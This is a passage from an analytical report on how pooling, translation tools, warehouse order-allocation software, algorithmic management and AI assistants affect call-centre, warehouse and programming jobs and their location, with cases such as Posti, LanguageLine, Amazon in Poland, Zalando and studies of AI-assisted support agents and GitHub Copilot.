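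Even a small delay can confuse a conversation. In *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (2025), people who held meetings through a translation tool reported that it mistranslated questions about who should speak first. They also couldn't always tell whether the tool had finished.

Such problems make calls longer and so increase the workload. In the example, once the workload rises by about 23%, the pool needs 70 people, as many as the separate desks. If translation makes the average call a quarter longer, pooling therefore saves nothing at a given wage. The savings from moving the calls abroad are far less sensitive to call length. For the 2,100 an hour that the home desks cost, the firm could employ 210 people at a wage of 10, enough for a workload of 196. Calls could take nearly four times as long before the move stopped saving money, although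 customers would presumably object well before that. Translation may therefore do more to change where firms put their call centres than to reduce the number of agents.

Outsourcing companies already market translation tools as a way to move work to lower-cost locations. TTEC promotes Egypt and South Africa as places to save money, and says that translation and accent-softening tools make such locations viable. Alorica's *Real-Time Digital* offers translation without separate language queues, and lists "Offshore Support Transition" among its uses. These are marketing claims, and neither company gives figures here on jobs moved.

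### When pooling saves less

The square-root rule assumes that busy moments at some desks are offset by quiet moments at others. A storm that delays parcels across Europe, or a fault in an app that every customer uses, raises demand at all five desks at once.

A pooled team copes worse with this kind of surprise because its spare capacity is a smaller share of its workload (16% instead of 40%). If demand is 10% higher than forecast everywhere, the share of callers answered within 20 seconds under Erlang C falls from 87% to 75% at the separate desks and from 89% to 51% in the pool. If planners forecast the peak correctly, the pool still needs fewer people than the separate desks (63 instead of 75). *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) examines how to adapt the rule for demand that is more volatile than planners anticipated. Adding spare staff guards against surprises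 but uses up some of the gain from pooling.

Pooling reduces random forecast error relative to call volume. Even a planner who knows the true average can't predict the exact number of calls in a given quarter-hour. By a formula that Koole and Li give, the average miss is about 15% when a desk expects 30 calls, but 6.5% when a pool expects 150. Pooling doesn't correct a wrong estimate of the average, which planners might make if nobody told them about a campaign.

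The rule also assumes that every agent is equally good at every call. An agent at a local desk may know that a customer's nearest pickup point closed last month, or that a particular hospital always sends the wrong form. Someone in a distant centre may have to look it up, and if the answer is wrong, the customer calls again. Repeat calls add to the workload in the same way as slow translation. In the example, one repeat call for every four original calls would cancel the pooling gain. Firms can reduce the loss by recording local knowledge in a shared database or by sending difficult calls to a few regional specialists.

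### Posti's two centres

In January 2026 the Finnish postal company Posti proposed to centralise customer service in Helsinki and Rovaniemi, a city on the Arctic Circle about 700 km further north. It planned to close the customer service points in Kuopio, Jyväskylä, Tampere and Lieto during the year, which would cut up to 44 permanent posts. After negotiations with staff, Posti (2026) confirmed that it would bring chat, phone and email service together at the two sites.

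The case is useful because no jobs move to a lower-wage country. Employing people in Helsinki is expensive, so pay alone is unlikely to explain the choice. Posti kept its two largest service centres, which is consistent with seeking scale. The calls are also partly tied to Finland by language, because Zendesk's translation tool doesn't support Finnish.

But pooling is only one possible reason for the 44 cuts. Paper mail has fallen by about 75% in ten years, and Posti says that automation already helps it handle 60% of the contacts that arrive through digital channels. Eurofound's *Posti, Internal restructuring in Finland* (2026) attributes the whole restructuring, which also covered mail sorting, delivery and shops, to falling mail volumes and automation. Posti hasn't said how many customer service agents it employed, how many calls they took or whether the six sites already shared a queue.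 If the sites did share one, closing four of them would bring no pooling gain, and the savings would have to come from elsewhere, such as rent and supervision.

Posti made 121 job cuts in total, down from a planned maximum of 172, partly because some employees moved to other jobs within the company. It didn't say how many of the 121 were in customer service.

### Who bears the forecast errors

When the forecast is wrong, a firm that has planned for little spare capacity must pay for idle time, let customers wait, or change workers' hours at short notice.

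LanguageLine, an American phone and video interpreting company owned by the call-centre company Teleperformance, took the last of these courses in 2025, according to *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (Huo, 2026). It began using NiCE, a workforce management program, to forecast call volume and set schedules. Interpreters found unpaid time off in their schedules a day ahead, or when they came back from lunch. One described seven hours off followed by an hour and a half of work in the evening. Yves Valerus, who interprets between Haitian Creole and English, earned 18% less from the company in 2025 than in 2024, and a part-time colleague's pay fell by over 70%. The one or two minutes between calls shrank to a mandatory 15 seconds, which is a more extreme version of what happens to agents in the pooling example.

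LanguageLine blamed lower demand, partly due to new government policies. Since demand and software changed in the same year, it's impossible to tell from the pay figures how much of the loss came from the software. The fragmented schedules are better evidence against the software. Workers said the company had cut hours before, but schedules became more broken up in 2025. LanguageLine acknowledged that schedules had been "more unpredictable than normal" and said it was adjusting the system. Daniel Schneider, a Harvard sociologist, told Huo that such software lets companies pass business uncertainty on to their workers.

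Unstable hours are common across American service jobs. Schneider and Harknett (2026), in *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?*, report survey results from 2023 to 2025 in which 59% of workers regularly got their schedules less than two weeks ahead. In the previous month, employers had changed the timing of a shift for 63% of workers and cancelled one for 15%. The survey covered food service, retail, logistics and hospitality, and these figures don't separate schedules made by software from those managers wrote by hand.

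Laws in ten American jurisdictions offer a partial test of whether firms need this instability to keep labour costs down. Most require two weeks' notice of schedules and extra pay for late changes. If last-minute changes were essential, employers might respond by offering fewer hours. Schneider and Harknett reviewed nine studies, three of them partly their own, and found no conclusive evidence of this. One study, based on survey answers from 87,123 workers, found that the share with at least two weeks' notice rose by 13 percentage points, with no significant change in usual weekly hours. Payroll data from three large retailers also showed no fall in total working time, though the days and starting times of shifts didn't become more regular.

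However, a study of four of the laws found a 9-point rise in part-time work, and another found that women's hours and employment in Oregon's grocery and food service businesses fell while men's rose. Many employers also seem to ignore the rules. In Seattle, almost half of workers still had less than two weeks' notice after the law took effect, so the lack of an effect on hours is less reassuring than it looks.

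In their advice to planners, Koole and Li argue that a centre can absorb most forecast errors as long as some of its agents have variable hours or can switch to other work. If they are right, a firm could limit the damage by paying a small group extra to accept late changes and leaving everyone else's schedule unchanged.

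## Warehouses: choosing the site and directing the work

Distance costs more in warehousing than in customer support, because a parcel has to leave from a building that holds the goods, while any agent with a connection can take a phone call. An online retailer with several warehouses can still choose which one ships each order. Retailers usually leave this decision, called order allocation, to software.

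### The cost of one parcel

For each warehouse that has the goods in stock, an allocation program can estimate

cost = labour + transport + (chance of late delivery × cost of a late delivery)

The cost of a late delivery includes refunds, complaints and customers who shop elsewhere next time.

Suppose labour costs 3.00 per parcel at a retailer's home warehouse and 1.00 at a warehouse across the border. Transport from abroad adds 1.20, so the foreign warehouse is cheaper at 2.20 per parcel. But if 15% of parcels from abroad arrive late, and each late one costs the retailer 8.00, late deliveries add an average of 1.20 per parcel. The foreign total rises to 3.40, so it is cheaper to send the parcel from the home warehouse.

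| Situation | Home | Abroad | Cheaper site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour only | 3.00 | 1.00 | Abroad |
| Labour and transport | 3.00 | 2.20 | Abroad |
| Next-day delivery, 15% late from abroad | 3.00 | 3.40 | Home |
| Three-day delivery, 2% late from abroad | 3.00 | 2.36 | Abroad |
| Next-day delivery during a strike at home, 50% late from home | 7.00 | 3.40 | Abroad |

The table is based on the assumption that the home warehouse is never late except during the strike. Sending a parcel from abroad is cheaper as long as the risk of lateness is less than 10 percentage points higher than from home. The retailer might therefore send urgent orders from the home warehouse and the rest from abroad.

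The program can react to the strike without any data about it. If parcels pile up at the home warehouse, the estimated chance of late delivery rises, and the same formula sends orders elsewhere. A breakdown or a snowstorm would have the same effect.

Wages matter less for a single order than the example implies. If the retailer is paying the day's staff at both sites anyway, sending one more parcel from abroad doesn't lower its wage bill, and it still pays for the transport. Wages matter more when managers plan next month's shifts, decide where to keep stock or choose where to build. Those earlier decisions also limit the program, which can't pick a warehouse that doesn't stock the product.

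### Amazon's warehouses in Poland and Czechia

The German services union Verdi has called strikes at Amazon since May 2013, according to Fortune (2015). It wants the company to pay warehouse staff under the collective agreements for retail and mail order. Amazon has refused, arguing that the staff are logistics workers, who have lower pay scales.

In October 2013, five months after the strikes began, Amazon announced new warehouses near Poznań and Wrocław in western Poland. Eurofound (2013) recorded plans for up to 6,000 permanent and 9,000 seasonal jobs by 2018. The first shipment to Germany left in late September 2014. In *Amazon in Poland*, Krafczyk (2014) reported that the three centres had 4,500 permanent and 7,500 seasonal employees by that December. Each centre cost about 100 million euros, according to *Amazon opens three logistics centers in Poland* (2014).

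Amazon had no Polish shopping site at the time. Grzeszak (2014) wrote in *What's It Like Working for the Leader of e-Commerce?* that the company had come to Poland for warehouse space and cheap labour rather than customers. Krafczyk put average warehouse pay in Poland at about 3.10 euros an hour and pay for similar German jobs at about 10 euros, roughly the same ratio as in the parcel example. A Polish union activist told Brave New Europe that until Amazon announced a Polish shopping site in January 2021, the Polish warehouses sent all their parcels to Germany or to other amazon.de customers.

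Tim Collins, who ran Amazon's European operations, said Poland's central location was a crucial reason for choosing it. He also told Retail Insight Network that Poland was more flexible, because warehouses there could operate on Sundays and the German ones didn't. Sunday operation helps with delivery speed as well as labour costs, since an order placed on Saturday night can leave a day earlier.

Amazon planned a Czech warehouse for 2015. Progressive International's *Czechs Don't Use Amazon, but Amazon Does Use Czechs* (2021), an activist account, describes a distribution hub that handled German orders and paid its staff half as much as their German colleagues. If the parcel example used that wage gap, the foreign warehouse would be cheaper by only 0.30, and a smaller chance of lateness, 4%, would be enough to keep the parcel at the home warehouse.

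These accounts don't show that the strikes caused Amazon to open warehouses in Poland, although the dates fit. The company was growing by 20% a year, by Collins's account, and would have needed new warehouses somewhere. The wage gap alone was a strong reason to choose Poland. The strikes may have made the decision easier or brought it forward.

The Polish warehouses did not replace the German ones. Collins told RetailDetail that Amazon did not intend to relocate or close any German site. Amazon had nine German centres with nearly 10,000 permanent employees in late 2014. It had about 16,000 German warehouse workers in July 2018 (Fortune, 2018) and 15 centres in October 2020 (Fortune, 2020). Amazon mostly moved growth abroad. Some of the new Polish jobs might otherwise have been created in Germany, but this is hard to call offshoring because the existing jobs stayed there. The orders that Amazon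 may have shifted on strike days are closer to offshoring.

### Orders on strike days

Amazon has consistently said that strikes don't delay deliveries. In 2014 Collins said, "The strikes haven't had any impact, period." As evidence, a spokeswoman told Fortune in December 2015 that the vast majority of employees were working and that Amazon could draw on 29 warehouses across Europe.

One possible explanation is that few people strike, so the German warehouses can keep up without moving orders elsewhere. Eurofound reports that some 1,700 workers joined a one-day strike in September 2016, when Amazon had about 11,000 employees in its German warehouses. At most about 15% of the warehouse employees were therefore on strike, because some of the strikers worked for the company's video service. A warehouse might cover a loss of that size with overtime, although the share of workers on strike at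 the five affected warehouses must have been higher.

Academic experts quoted in the German press that November expected the strikes to have no noticeable effect, because Amazon would divert the work to warehouses in other EU countries. Eurofound's account includes no order counts to test this prediction. Activists who supported the Polish workers said that managers had increased working hours in Poland to offset German strikes. This would be more direct evidence of diversion, but it comes from one side of the dispute.

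Unions have tried to coordinate across borders. During the Prime Day sale in July 2018, Amazon workers in Poland did only the bare minimum while German workers were on strike. In the parcel example, a slowdown in Poland during a strike at home raises the chance of late delivery from both places, so the retailer has no reliable warehouse to switch to.

Much less is on record about Amazon's software than about its warehouses, but people often describe the case as if the software moved work away from strikers or to places with low wages.

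| Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Polish warehouses regularly filled German orders | Amazon, journalists and a Polish union activist agree |
| Customer, product and route determine which warehouse fills an order | Collins said so in 2014 |
| Amazon moved orders abroad on strike days | Plausible, but these accounts contain no order counts |
| The software takes wages into account | Inferred from the wage gap |
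| The software reacts to strikes | Inferred; managers could also have moved the orders themselves |

Collins's statement that "customer, product and route" decide where an order goes is the only description of the rule in these accounts. Wages are not on that list, and the software may work without wage data. Once Amazon had built large warehouses in Poland and stocked them, a program that looked only for available goods and a fast route would send many German orders there. In that case, people took wages into account when they chose the site, and the software only routed orders to it. Counts of the parcels leaving each warehouse before, during and after a strike would show whether work moved, but not whether software or a manager moved it.

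### Zalando's Erfurt warehouse

The German fashion retailer Zalando looks at first like a second case. Employees at its Erfurt warehouse went on strike in October 2025 for a collective agreement (Van Rompaey, 2025, *Strike at Zalando distribution center*). The trade union Verdi called another strike at Erfurt and Mönchengladbach in December. On 8 January 2026, Zalando announced that it would close the Erfurt warehouse at the end of September (Eurofound, 2026). The warehouse had 2,700 employees. Verdi called the decision perfidious (FashionUnited, *Zalando to close Erfurt site in Germany impacting 2,700 employees*).

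But most of the evidence suggests that the work stayed in Germany. Zalando had bought a competitor, About You, in 2025, and said it was closing the Erfurt warehouse to adjust the capacity of the combined network. It said it would also stop using three contractor-run warehouses outside Germany. When it announced the closure, Zalando was already building a new warehouse in Giessen, in the neighbouring state of Hesse, so it had probably planned that warehouse before the autumn strikes. Eurofound's *Zalando, Business expansion in Germany* (2026) says that Zalando chose the Giessen site for faster deliveries and expects it to employ up to 1,700 people in the longer term. Zalando's co-chief executive hoped that some of the Erfurt staff would find jobs there.

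In July Zalando also announced an office in Bucharest. Eurofound's *Zalando, Internal restructuring in European Union* (2026) lists its planned jobs, about 60, in the same entry as 2,100 job losses at Erfurt and 200 in Berlin. Sixty office jobs couldn't replace the warehouse work lost at Erfurt. The office may take over some of the Berlin work, but the entry doesn't describe what its staff will do.

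The Erfurt closure is therefore better described as centralisation after a merger. Some of the site's orders may still be filled from cheaper countries, because Zalando's remaining 14 warehouses are spread over seven countries and the company wants any of them to be able to fill orders for either brand. Such a network makes it easier to close a site, whether or not the work leaves the country.

### How software directs a picker

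A retailer can use the same kind of data to compare warehouses and to direct the people inside them. A warehouse management system records the shelf and quantity of every item. When an order arrives, the system breaks it into picks, puts them in sequence and assigns them to a worker. The worker gets the next shelf location from a handheld scanner or a headset, takes the item and confirms the pick by scanning a barcode or speaking. The system then updates the stock and gives the next instruction.

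Each confirmation also records the time and the worker's name. The system can use these records to calculate each worker's pick rate (items collected per hour) and show managers who is behind. It can also show gaps between scans. A worker in a British warehouse said managers would ask about gaps of 15 or 20 minutes.

In larger warehouses, a planning program then uses the expected orders to estimate how many people each task and shift will need, much as in a call centre. It offers unfilled shifts to temporary workers through an online portal, and some systems also produce their contracts. A manager at one British warehouse counted more than 600 shift patterns there.

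These details come from *Humans in Digitalised Logistics* (Zanoni, Alberti and colleagues, 2025), a study of nine companies in Belgium, western Poland and northern England. It draws on 152 interviews inside the companies and 85 with unions, recruiters, technology suppliers and others. All nine companies used a warehouse management system, but only four warehouses had machines that bring the goods to the worker, and three had robots. AI had little noticeable effect on the jobs. The researchers chose companies that differed from one another, so the results show how the tools work in practice but not how common each effect is.

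*Algorithmic Management practices in regular workplaces* (Rani, Pesole and González Vázquez, 2024), a study for the Joint Research Centre and the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, covers a wider range of countries. Its logistics cases are a robotic warehouse and a mail centre in Italy, and a private grocery warehouse and a public food distribution system in India. In France and South Africa, the researchers relied on interviews because they couldn't arrange full case studies. Many companies refused to take part, and those that agreed had a say in who was interviewed. Supervisors sat in on interviews with workers at the Italian warehouse, so favourable statements from those interviews are weak evidence, and any complaints would deserve more weight than usual.

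### Skill and training

Pickers now need to know much less about the warehouse. The head of a Belgian technology supplier told Zanoni and colleagues that operators once had to know the products, but now the system guides them. This is deskilling in the sense discussed for freight forwarding, and warehouse technology suppliers present it as an advantage.

Training is correspondingly short. A picker in Poland had about 15 minutes of instruction and thought a quick learner needed two hours. A Polish consultant estimated an hour of training on the device plus a tour, and a week to reach a reasonable speed. The consultant's company sells such systems, but the picker's account is similar. Reaching the full target can take longer. At one Belgian warehouse, new employees pick for their first weeks or months until they meet it, and only then train for another role.

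Language also matters less in warehouses than in call centres, because pickers never talk to customers. One Polish food retailer set up voice instructions in Ukrainian and later in Spanish, for Colombian workers.

Automation has also created some skilled jobs, though not necessarily for the same people or at the same company. At one highly automated British food warehouse, more than 50 engineers maintained the equipment. All of them worked for the equipment supplier, so the retailer had in effect outsourced the most skilled work in the building.

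In South Africa the complaint was almost the opposite. Pickers had learned to use scanners and drive forklifts, and managers held them responsible for mistakes, but the company still classified and paid them as general workers. As this case illustrates, a low wage is poor evidence of how much skill a job takes.

### Pace and autonomy

Software can speed up work by removing pauses as well as by setting targets. In the Italian robotic warehouse, about 2,000 robots carry shelves to workers at fixed stations, and a light marks the bin with the right item. The workers said this reduced fatigue. Cirillo and colleagues (2022), cited by Rani and colleagues, found that workers in similar warehouses stowed about 25% more items per hour. Those workers no longer had to walk, but they lost control over when the next shelf arrived.

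Both findings can be true, because a worker who walks 20,000 steps a day gets tired but can slow down a little between shelves, while at a fixed station the machine sets the pace. Interviewees at the Italian warehouse described the software's instructions as suggestions, which is hard to reconcile with a light that points to a single bin.

Some pressure comes from how managers use targets. At one small South African warehouse, a worker said managers sometimes raised a group's daily target from 500 tonnes to 1,000 without adding staff. At another, packers worked at 15 stations along a conveyor belt and had to meet an hourly rate. Those at the front took the large orders, which were quicker to pack per item, and left single items for those at the back, who then couldn't reach the rate. A supervisor started sharing out the work by hand, which a packer said solved the problem. The company dismissed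 the supervisor for blocking a passageway with the goods.

The episode shows a weakness of individual pick and pack rates, which depend on the orders a person gets, the network and the weight of the items, as well as on effort. One South African driver's scanner gave a quantity of 100 when the order needed 10, and the extra items were then treated as attempted theft at a security check. In a British warehouse, two weeks below target triggered an automatic email that the manager had to forward and that could lead to dismissal. Zanoni and colleagues found this in only one of the nine companies they studied.

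Other companies used the same kind of data more gently. One warehouse in the European study measured productivity by team, and workers there reported less stress and more willingness to help each other. Staff turnover was also lower, which suggests that the employer may have benefited too. At the private warehouse in India, software assigned orders to pickers at the local sites, but at the central site a person still assigned them, based on knowledge of each picker's experience.

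### Health and other benefits

Machines can make warehouse work physically easier. One British worker went from walking 20,000 steps a day to between 1,000 and 2,000 after the warehouse installed automatic storage. At a Belgian site, mechanical arms lift the heaviest goods. A British union officer said that automation had helped some older colleagues stay in work longer, and interviewees in Italy said that robots made picking and stowing more accessible to women.

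Some workers, especially students and others who didn't plan to stay, also liked the simplicity of the work. They knew what to do, had little responsibility and didn't have to think about the job after their shift.

The physical benefits come with different strains. People at fixed stations stand for hours and repeat the same few movements, and some develop back pain because the screens are at the wrong height. A worker in Belgium got a sore spot from wearing a headset for eight hours a day. If the software that finds the fastest route does not account for weight, a picker may also have to lift a heavy box at an awkward moment because it is on the shortest path.

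Employers can catch such problems by consulting workers before buying technology. At a Belgian car-parts warehouse, tests of a handheld scanner ended after workers complained of neck strain. A British supermarket company let workers try a robotic picking arm and decided against it when the workers said it still wasn't what they needed. In most of the warehouses, however, managers and suppliers made these decisions with little or no input from staff.

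Mental strain is harder to separate from the rest of the job. Workers in all three European regions knew the system recorded what they did, and those whose employers enforced individual targets described anxiety. But neither study followed the same people before and after a system was introduced, or measured injuries against a comparison group. The health evidence comes from interviews, which can reveal problems but are a poor way to estimate their size.

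### Differences between countries

The equipment was often similar, but the conditions around it differed considerably.

| Country | Targets and monitoring | Pay and hours | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belgium | Performance records help decide which agency workers get permanent jobs | Same basic pay for agency staff; strict limits on hours | Zanoni and colleagues |
| Poland | Individual bonuses can exceed 20% of base pay | Some workers without employee status do 12 to 16 hours, with no overtime rate, holiday pay or sick pay | Zanoni and colleagues |
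| United Kingdom | Varies by company, from team targets to automatic warnings | Equal pay for agency staff after 12 weeks | Zanoni and colleagues |
| Italy | Managers say that they judge quality by observation; one worker mentioned a daily target | Mostly permanent contracts | Rani and colleagues |
| India, private warehouse | Hourly pick rates; retraining for those below the minimum | Monthly rewards for the best performers | Rani and colleagues |
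| South Africa | Managers change targets without consultation | No pay for time spent in the toilet; some shifts end early without pay | Rani and colleagues |

Rani and colleagues think that legal safeguards explain some of the contrast between Europe and the other two countries. That is plausible, but the Italian mail centre was still testing its software, and the supervisors' presence at the Italian warehouse may exaggerate the contrast. The European study gives a better comparison because the same team used similar methods in each country. But employment practices in that study differed widely even within one country. One Polish company hired about 80% of its warehouse workers through 15 agencies, while another employed most of its staff directly.

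Labour costs also affect how much technology a firm buys. An Indian entrepreneur who builds warehouse robots said that where labour is cheap, "the only algorithm that works is adding more people." A retailer that moves to a low-wage country therefore has less reason to automate there. It may still use scanners and pick rates, which cost far less than robots.

### Employed drivers and postal workers

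A firm can't move a delivery driver's job abroad, because the driver has to be where the customers are, but it can move the planning. At the Italian mail centre, which had 32 employees, postal workers used to sort the mail by area and work out their own routes, which required knowing individual streets and house numbers. Now they scan each item, and the software sorts the mail and produces an itinerary with a time slot for every stop.

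The postal workers can still leave the suggested route, and nobody formally enforces the time slots. Staff said they had more time for deliveries and could help colleagues more easily because everybody followed the same process. The site manager also said the workers started the day without a supervisor's instructions. But they now cover a larger area, and some routes seem odd to them, such as when they pass a house and have to come back to it later. A newcomer could presumably learn to do the round sooner than before, although Rani and colleagues don't report training times.

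Drivers in South Africa described much tighter control. They had to complete half of the day's deliveries by 11 a.m., or a clerk would ask why. They received no overtime pay for deliveries after 5 p.m., and said managers threatened to dismiss them if they missed targets. Cameras in the trucks monitored whether drivers wore seat belts, and one worker said drivers were even scared to cough.

France's data protection authority received complaints from logistics workers whose supervisors commented on Monday about what the workers had done at the weekend. The GPS trackers in the workers' company vehicles stayed on after work. The authority also found software that companies had introduced to encourage fuel-efficient driving and that monitored drivers in many other ways.

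### Whether quick training makes relocation easier

If pickers can start after an hour of training, a retailer can staff a new warehouse almost anywhere with enough people and good roads. Amazon's Polish warehouses had about 12,000 employees, most of them seasonal, within three months of the first shipment. Amazon said they shipped more in their first month than any of its earlier European warehouses had. The company could hardly have opened them in time for Christmas if the job had taken a year to learn.

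Shorter training seems to save more time than money, though. At the 2014 wages, a retailer would save about 11,000 euros a year on each full-time worker by hiring in Poland instead of Germany. If extra transport used up 60% of that, as in the parcel example, about 4,400 euros would remain. If new employees worked at half speed during 12 weeks of training, at 40 hours a week, the Polish warehouse would lose 240 hours of work per person, worth about 740 euros. With one week of training, it would lose about 60 euros. Shorter training would therefore save about 680 euros per person, but the move would pay for itself within the first year either way.

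Warehouses also have to train replacements for many of the people who leave. Cutting the training from 12 weeks to one saves 680 euros per replacement in Poland and 2,200 in Germany, because an hour of lost work costs more in Germany. Once both sites are open, faster training therefore helps the higher-cost German site more.

Algorithmic management also lets employers bring in migrant workers instead of moving the warehouse. Zanoni and colleagues found that companies in all three regions relied heavily on migrants, and that simple instructions in several languages made this easier. Both strategies have been used in western Poland. Firms built warehouses there to serve Western Europe at lower wages, and the region now depends increasingly on workers from Ukraine and other countries further east. Lower labour costs there don't always justify the distance. Average labour costs in 2024 were 17.30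 euros an hour in Poland, 29.20 in the United Kingdom and 48.20 in Belgium. If labour costs per parcel followed the same ratios, and transport still cost 1.20 euros for each euro of Polish labour, sending a parcel from Poland would be cheaper than sending it locally in Belgium but not in the United Kingdom, even before counting the risk of delay.

Neither Zanoni and colleagues nor Rani and colleagues test whether shorter training leads firms to relocate. To test this, researchers would need to follow many warehouses over time and compare sites where training became shorter with similar ones where it didn't. They would also need to separate the effect of training from that of automation, which often arrives at the same time but discourages relocation. A retailer that has spent heavily on fixed storage machinery can't easily move it, and with fewer pickers to pay, it has less to gain from lower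 wages.

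## AI assistants and the experience gap between sites

A warehouse picker needs little experience because a scanner gives each instruction. Older software could rarely do the same for a support agent or a programmer, whose next step depends on what a customer writes or what a piece of code does. Assistants built on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now suggest a reply to a customer, find the right page of a manual or explain a colleague's code.

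Such assistants could lead firms to offshore more jobs, or they could replace the workers who already hold offshored jobs. A new or distant office usually knows less about a firm's products and customers than headquarters does, and its staff may be writing in a second language. If an assistant supplies some of the missing knowledge, distance becomes less of a disadvantage and more jobs should move. But firms have tended to send abroad the tasks that they could write down as a procedure, and those tasks are also easy to automate, so the assistant may replace the distant worker instead.

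Ide and Talamas, in *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, built a model in which either outcome can happen. An advanced economy specialises in solving hard problems, and an emerging economy does routine knowledge work. According to IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?*, the result depends on how capable the AI is. If it is about as good as an ordinary worker, the emerging economy uses it for routine work, its most knowledgeable people move up to problem-solving, and it might start to export expertise. If the AI is as good as an expert, it adds problem solvers in the advanced economy, where most of the data centres are, and they need more routine work from abroad. Better AI would then increase offshoring. That conclusion seems fragile, because a system that can solve hard problems can usually do routine work too, so the conclusion holds only if people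 abroad remain cheaper than the software.

### Support agents in the Philippines

The best-known evidence that an AI assistant helps distant workers comes from an American company that sells business software to smaller firms. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) analysed 3 million text chats by 5,172 of its support agents, some employed by the company and others by its contractors. Most agents (89%) were outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines, and they answered technical questions from American business owners. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

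The assistant used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model far weaker than current ones. The assistant's developer trained the model further on past chats, giving extra weight to those by the best agents. During a conversation, the assistant suggested replies to the agent and provided links to technical documents. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, because only two people gave the training. Managers also put members of the same team in different sessions to avoid disrupting the service. As a result, agents who did the same job in the same office got the tool in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how each agent's output changed with how output changed over the same months among agents who didn't have the tool. The comparison controls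 for lasting differences between agents and for events that affect everyone, like tax season.

Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The fifth of agents with the weakest earlier performance improved by 36%. The strongest fifth showed no significant gain, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Agents in their first month resolved about 0.7 more problems an hour, compared with an overall average of about 2, while those with more than a year in the job showed no gain. A pilot with about 50 workers, half of them chosen at random to get the tool, had similar results. However, the researchers had no record of who was in the control group, so they compared the workers who got the tool with all the other agents.

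New agents with the assistant went from 1.8 to 2.5 resolved problems an hour in two months, while those without it took eight to ten. Some of this difference may be because the agents who got the assistant were already a little better. But agents who received it in their fifth month had been improving at the normal rate until then, and improved faster afterwards.

Agents seem to have kept part of the improvement even without the assistant. During outages, those who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, though outages were rare, so this estimate is noisy. The weaker agents' messages also became more similar to those of the strongest, as one would expect if the tool passed on the best agents' methods.

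Attrition was also about 10 percentage points lower among agents with less than six months in the job, compared with a normal rate of 25%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are more cautious about this result. A person leaves only once, so they couldn't compare the same agent before and after getting the tool, and managers may have given it to people they expected to stay.

In a survey that accompanied a later experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, agents rated faster replies highest among the specific benefits, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026). But a survey of opinions can't show how much more work they did.

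None of this shows that jobs moved. Most of the agents were already abroad when the tool arrived, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on pay, how many people the company wanted to employ or whom it hired. They calculated that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours. If it made that cut evenly, most of the lost hours would be in the Philippines. It might instead keep the staff if better service led more customers to ask for help.

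### How much the experience gap costs

The figures from the support study can be used to estimate how much the choice of site depends on faster learning. If an hour of work costs 30 at home and 10 abroad, as in the earlier examples, an experienced agent at home who resolves 2.5 problems an hour costs 12.00 per problem. A new agent abroad who resolves 1.8 an hour costs 5.56 per problem, and 4.00 after catching up. The foreign site is therefore cheaper from the first day, with or without an assistant.

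If new agents improve steadily, one who takes nine months to catch up loses about 1.3 months of output, compared with about 0.3 for one who takes two months. The assistant therefore saves roughly a month's pay per recruit, or 1,600 for a month of 160 hours at the foreign wage. The wage difference saves twice that amount every month.

The assistant can change the decision when the wage gap is smaller. If an hour abroad cost 24, a new agent there would cost 13.33 per problem, more than the experienced agent at home. After catching up, the new agent would cost only 9.60. Faster learning also matters more where turnover is high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year, so a site may always have many beginners.

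These calculations assume that the foreign site can do the work at all. For a job that takes years to learn, or one where customers can't understand the agent, the gap may be much larger than the one between 1.8 and 2.5.

### Accent and translation software

Accent-changing software shifts an agent's pronunciation towards an accent the customer is used to and plays the altered voice a moment later. The agent still has to speak the customer's language. Live translation software usually turns the speech into text, translates the text and reads the translation aloud, so it has more steps at which it can make a mistake or cause a delay.

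Accent software could help companies move English-language calls to more places where people already speak English, such as parts of India or South Africa, while translation software could help them move German calls to a city where hardly anyone speaks German.

No independent study seems to link either tool to relocation; the only such claims come from marketing by companies such as TTEC and Alorica. The support study offers some independent evidence about language, but not about location. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to score the agents' written English from 1 to 5 for clarity and for how closely it resembled an American's. Filipino agents often wished customers "a blessed day", for example, which is correct but unusual in the United States. Most scores were above 4 before agents had the assistant, and they rose further afterwards, more in the Philippines than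 in the United States.

Customers also became friendlier and asked to speak to a manager almost a quarter less often, but their satisfaction scores didn't change. Language help therefore seems to have made conversations more pleasant without removing a serious obstacle, perhaps because the company had already hired people who wrote English well. It could matter more on the phone, where customers have to understand the agent's accent, or at a site where fewer agents speak good English.

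### GitHub Copilot and the contract reviews

Programming takes longer to learn than most support work, and companies have offshored it for decades. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) tested whether an AI assistant changed how many programmers companies hired, at what level, and where. Raymond also worked on the support study. The paper used customer records from GitHub, which is owned by Microsoft, where Dillon is a researcher.

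Companies use GitHub to store software code and review changes to it. GitHub Copilot, which went on sale to large companies in January 2023, suggests code as a programmer types and answers questions about existing code. Raymond and Dillon followed 5,414 multinational firms with headquarters in Europe or the Americas until June 2025. Together they employed 45 million people, including 38% of American programmers. The hiring figures came from Revelio Labs, a company that reconstructs careers from online profiles, mainly on LinkedIn.

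Simply comparing firms with and without Copilot would be misleading, because adopters had been hiring faster beforehand and technical hiring had started to fall ten months before the launch. Depending on the measure, such a comparison can suggest either that adopters' hiring fell by 10% or that their technical workforce grew by 7%.

Raymond and Dillon addressed this problem by using the dates of contract reviews. Every firm in the sample was already a GitHub customer and had a contract review scheduled. A large company must involve its lawyers, security staff and purchasing department when it buys new software, and a review already brings them together. A firm with a review in February 2023 could therefore adopt Copilot more easily than one that had to wait until November. The firms and GitHub had fixed these schedules before Copilot went on sale, so the dates had no obvious connection with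 hiring plans.

A year after the review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for the review. The reviewed firms' monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, of about 14% lower to less than 1% lower.

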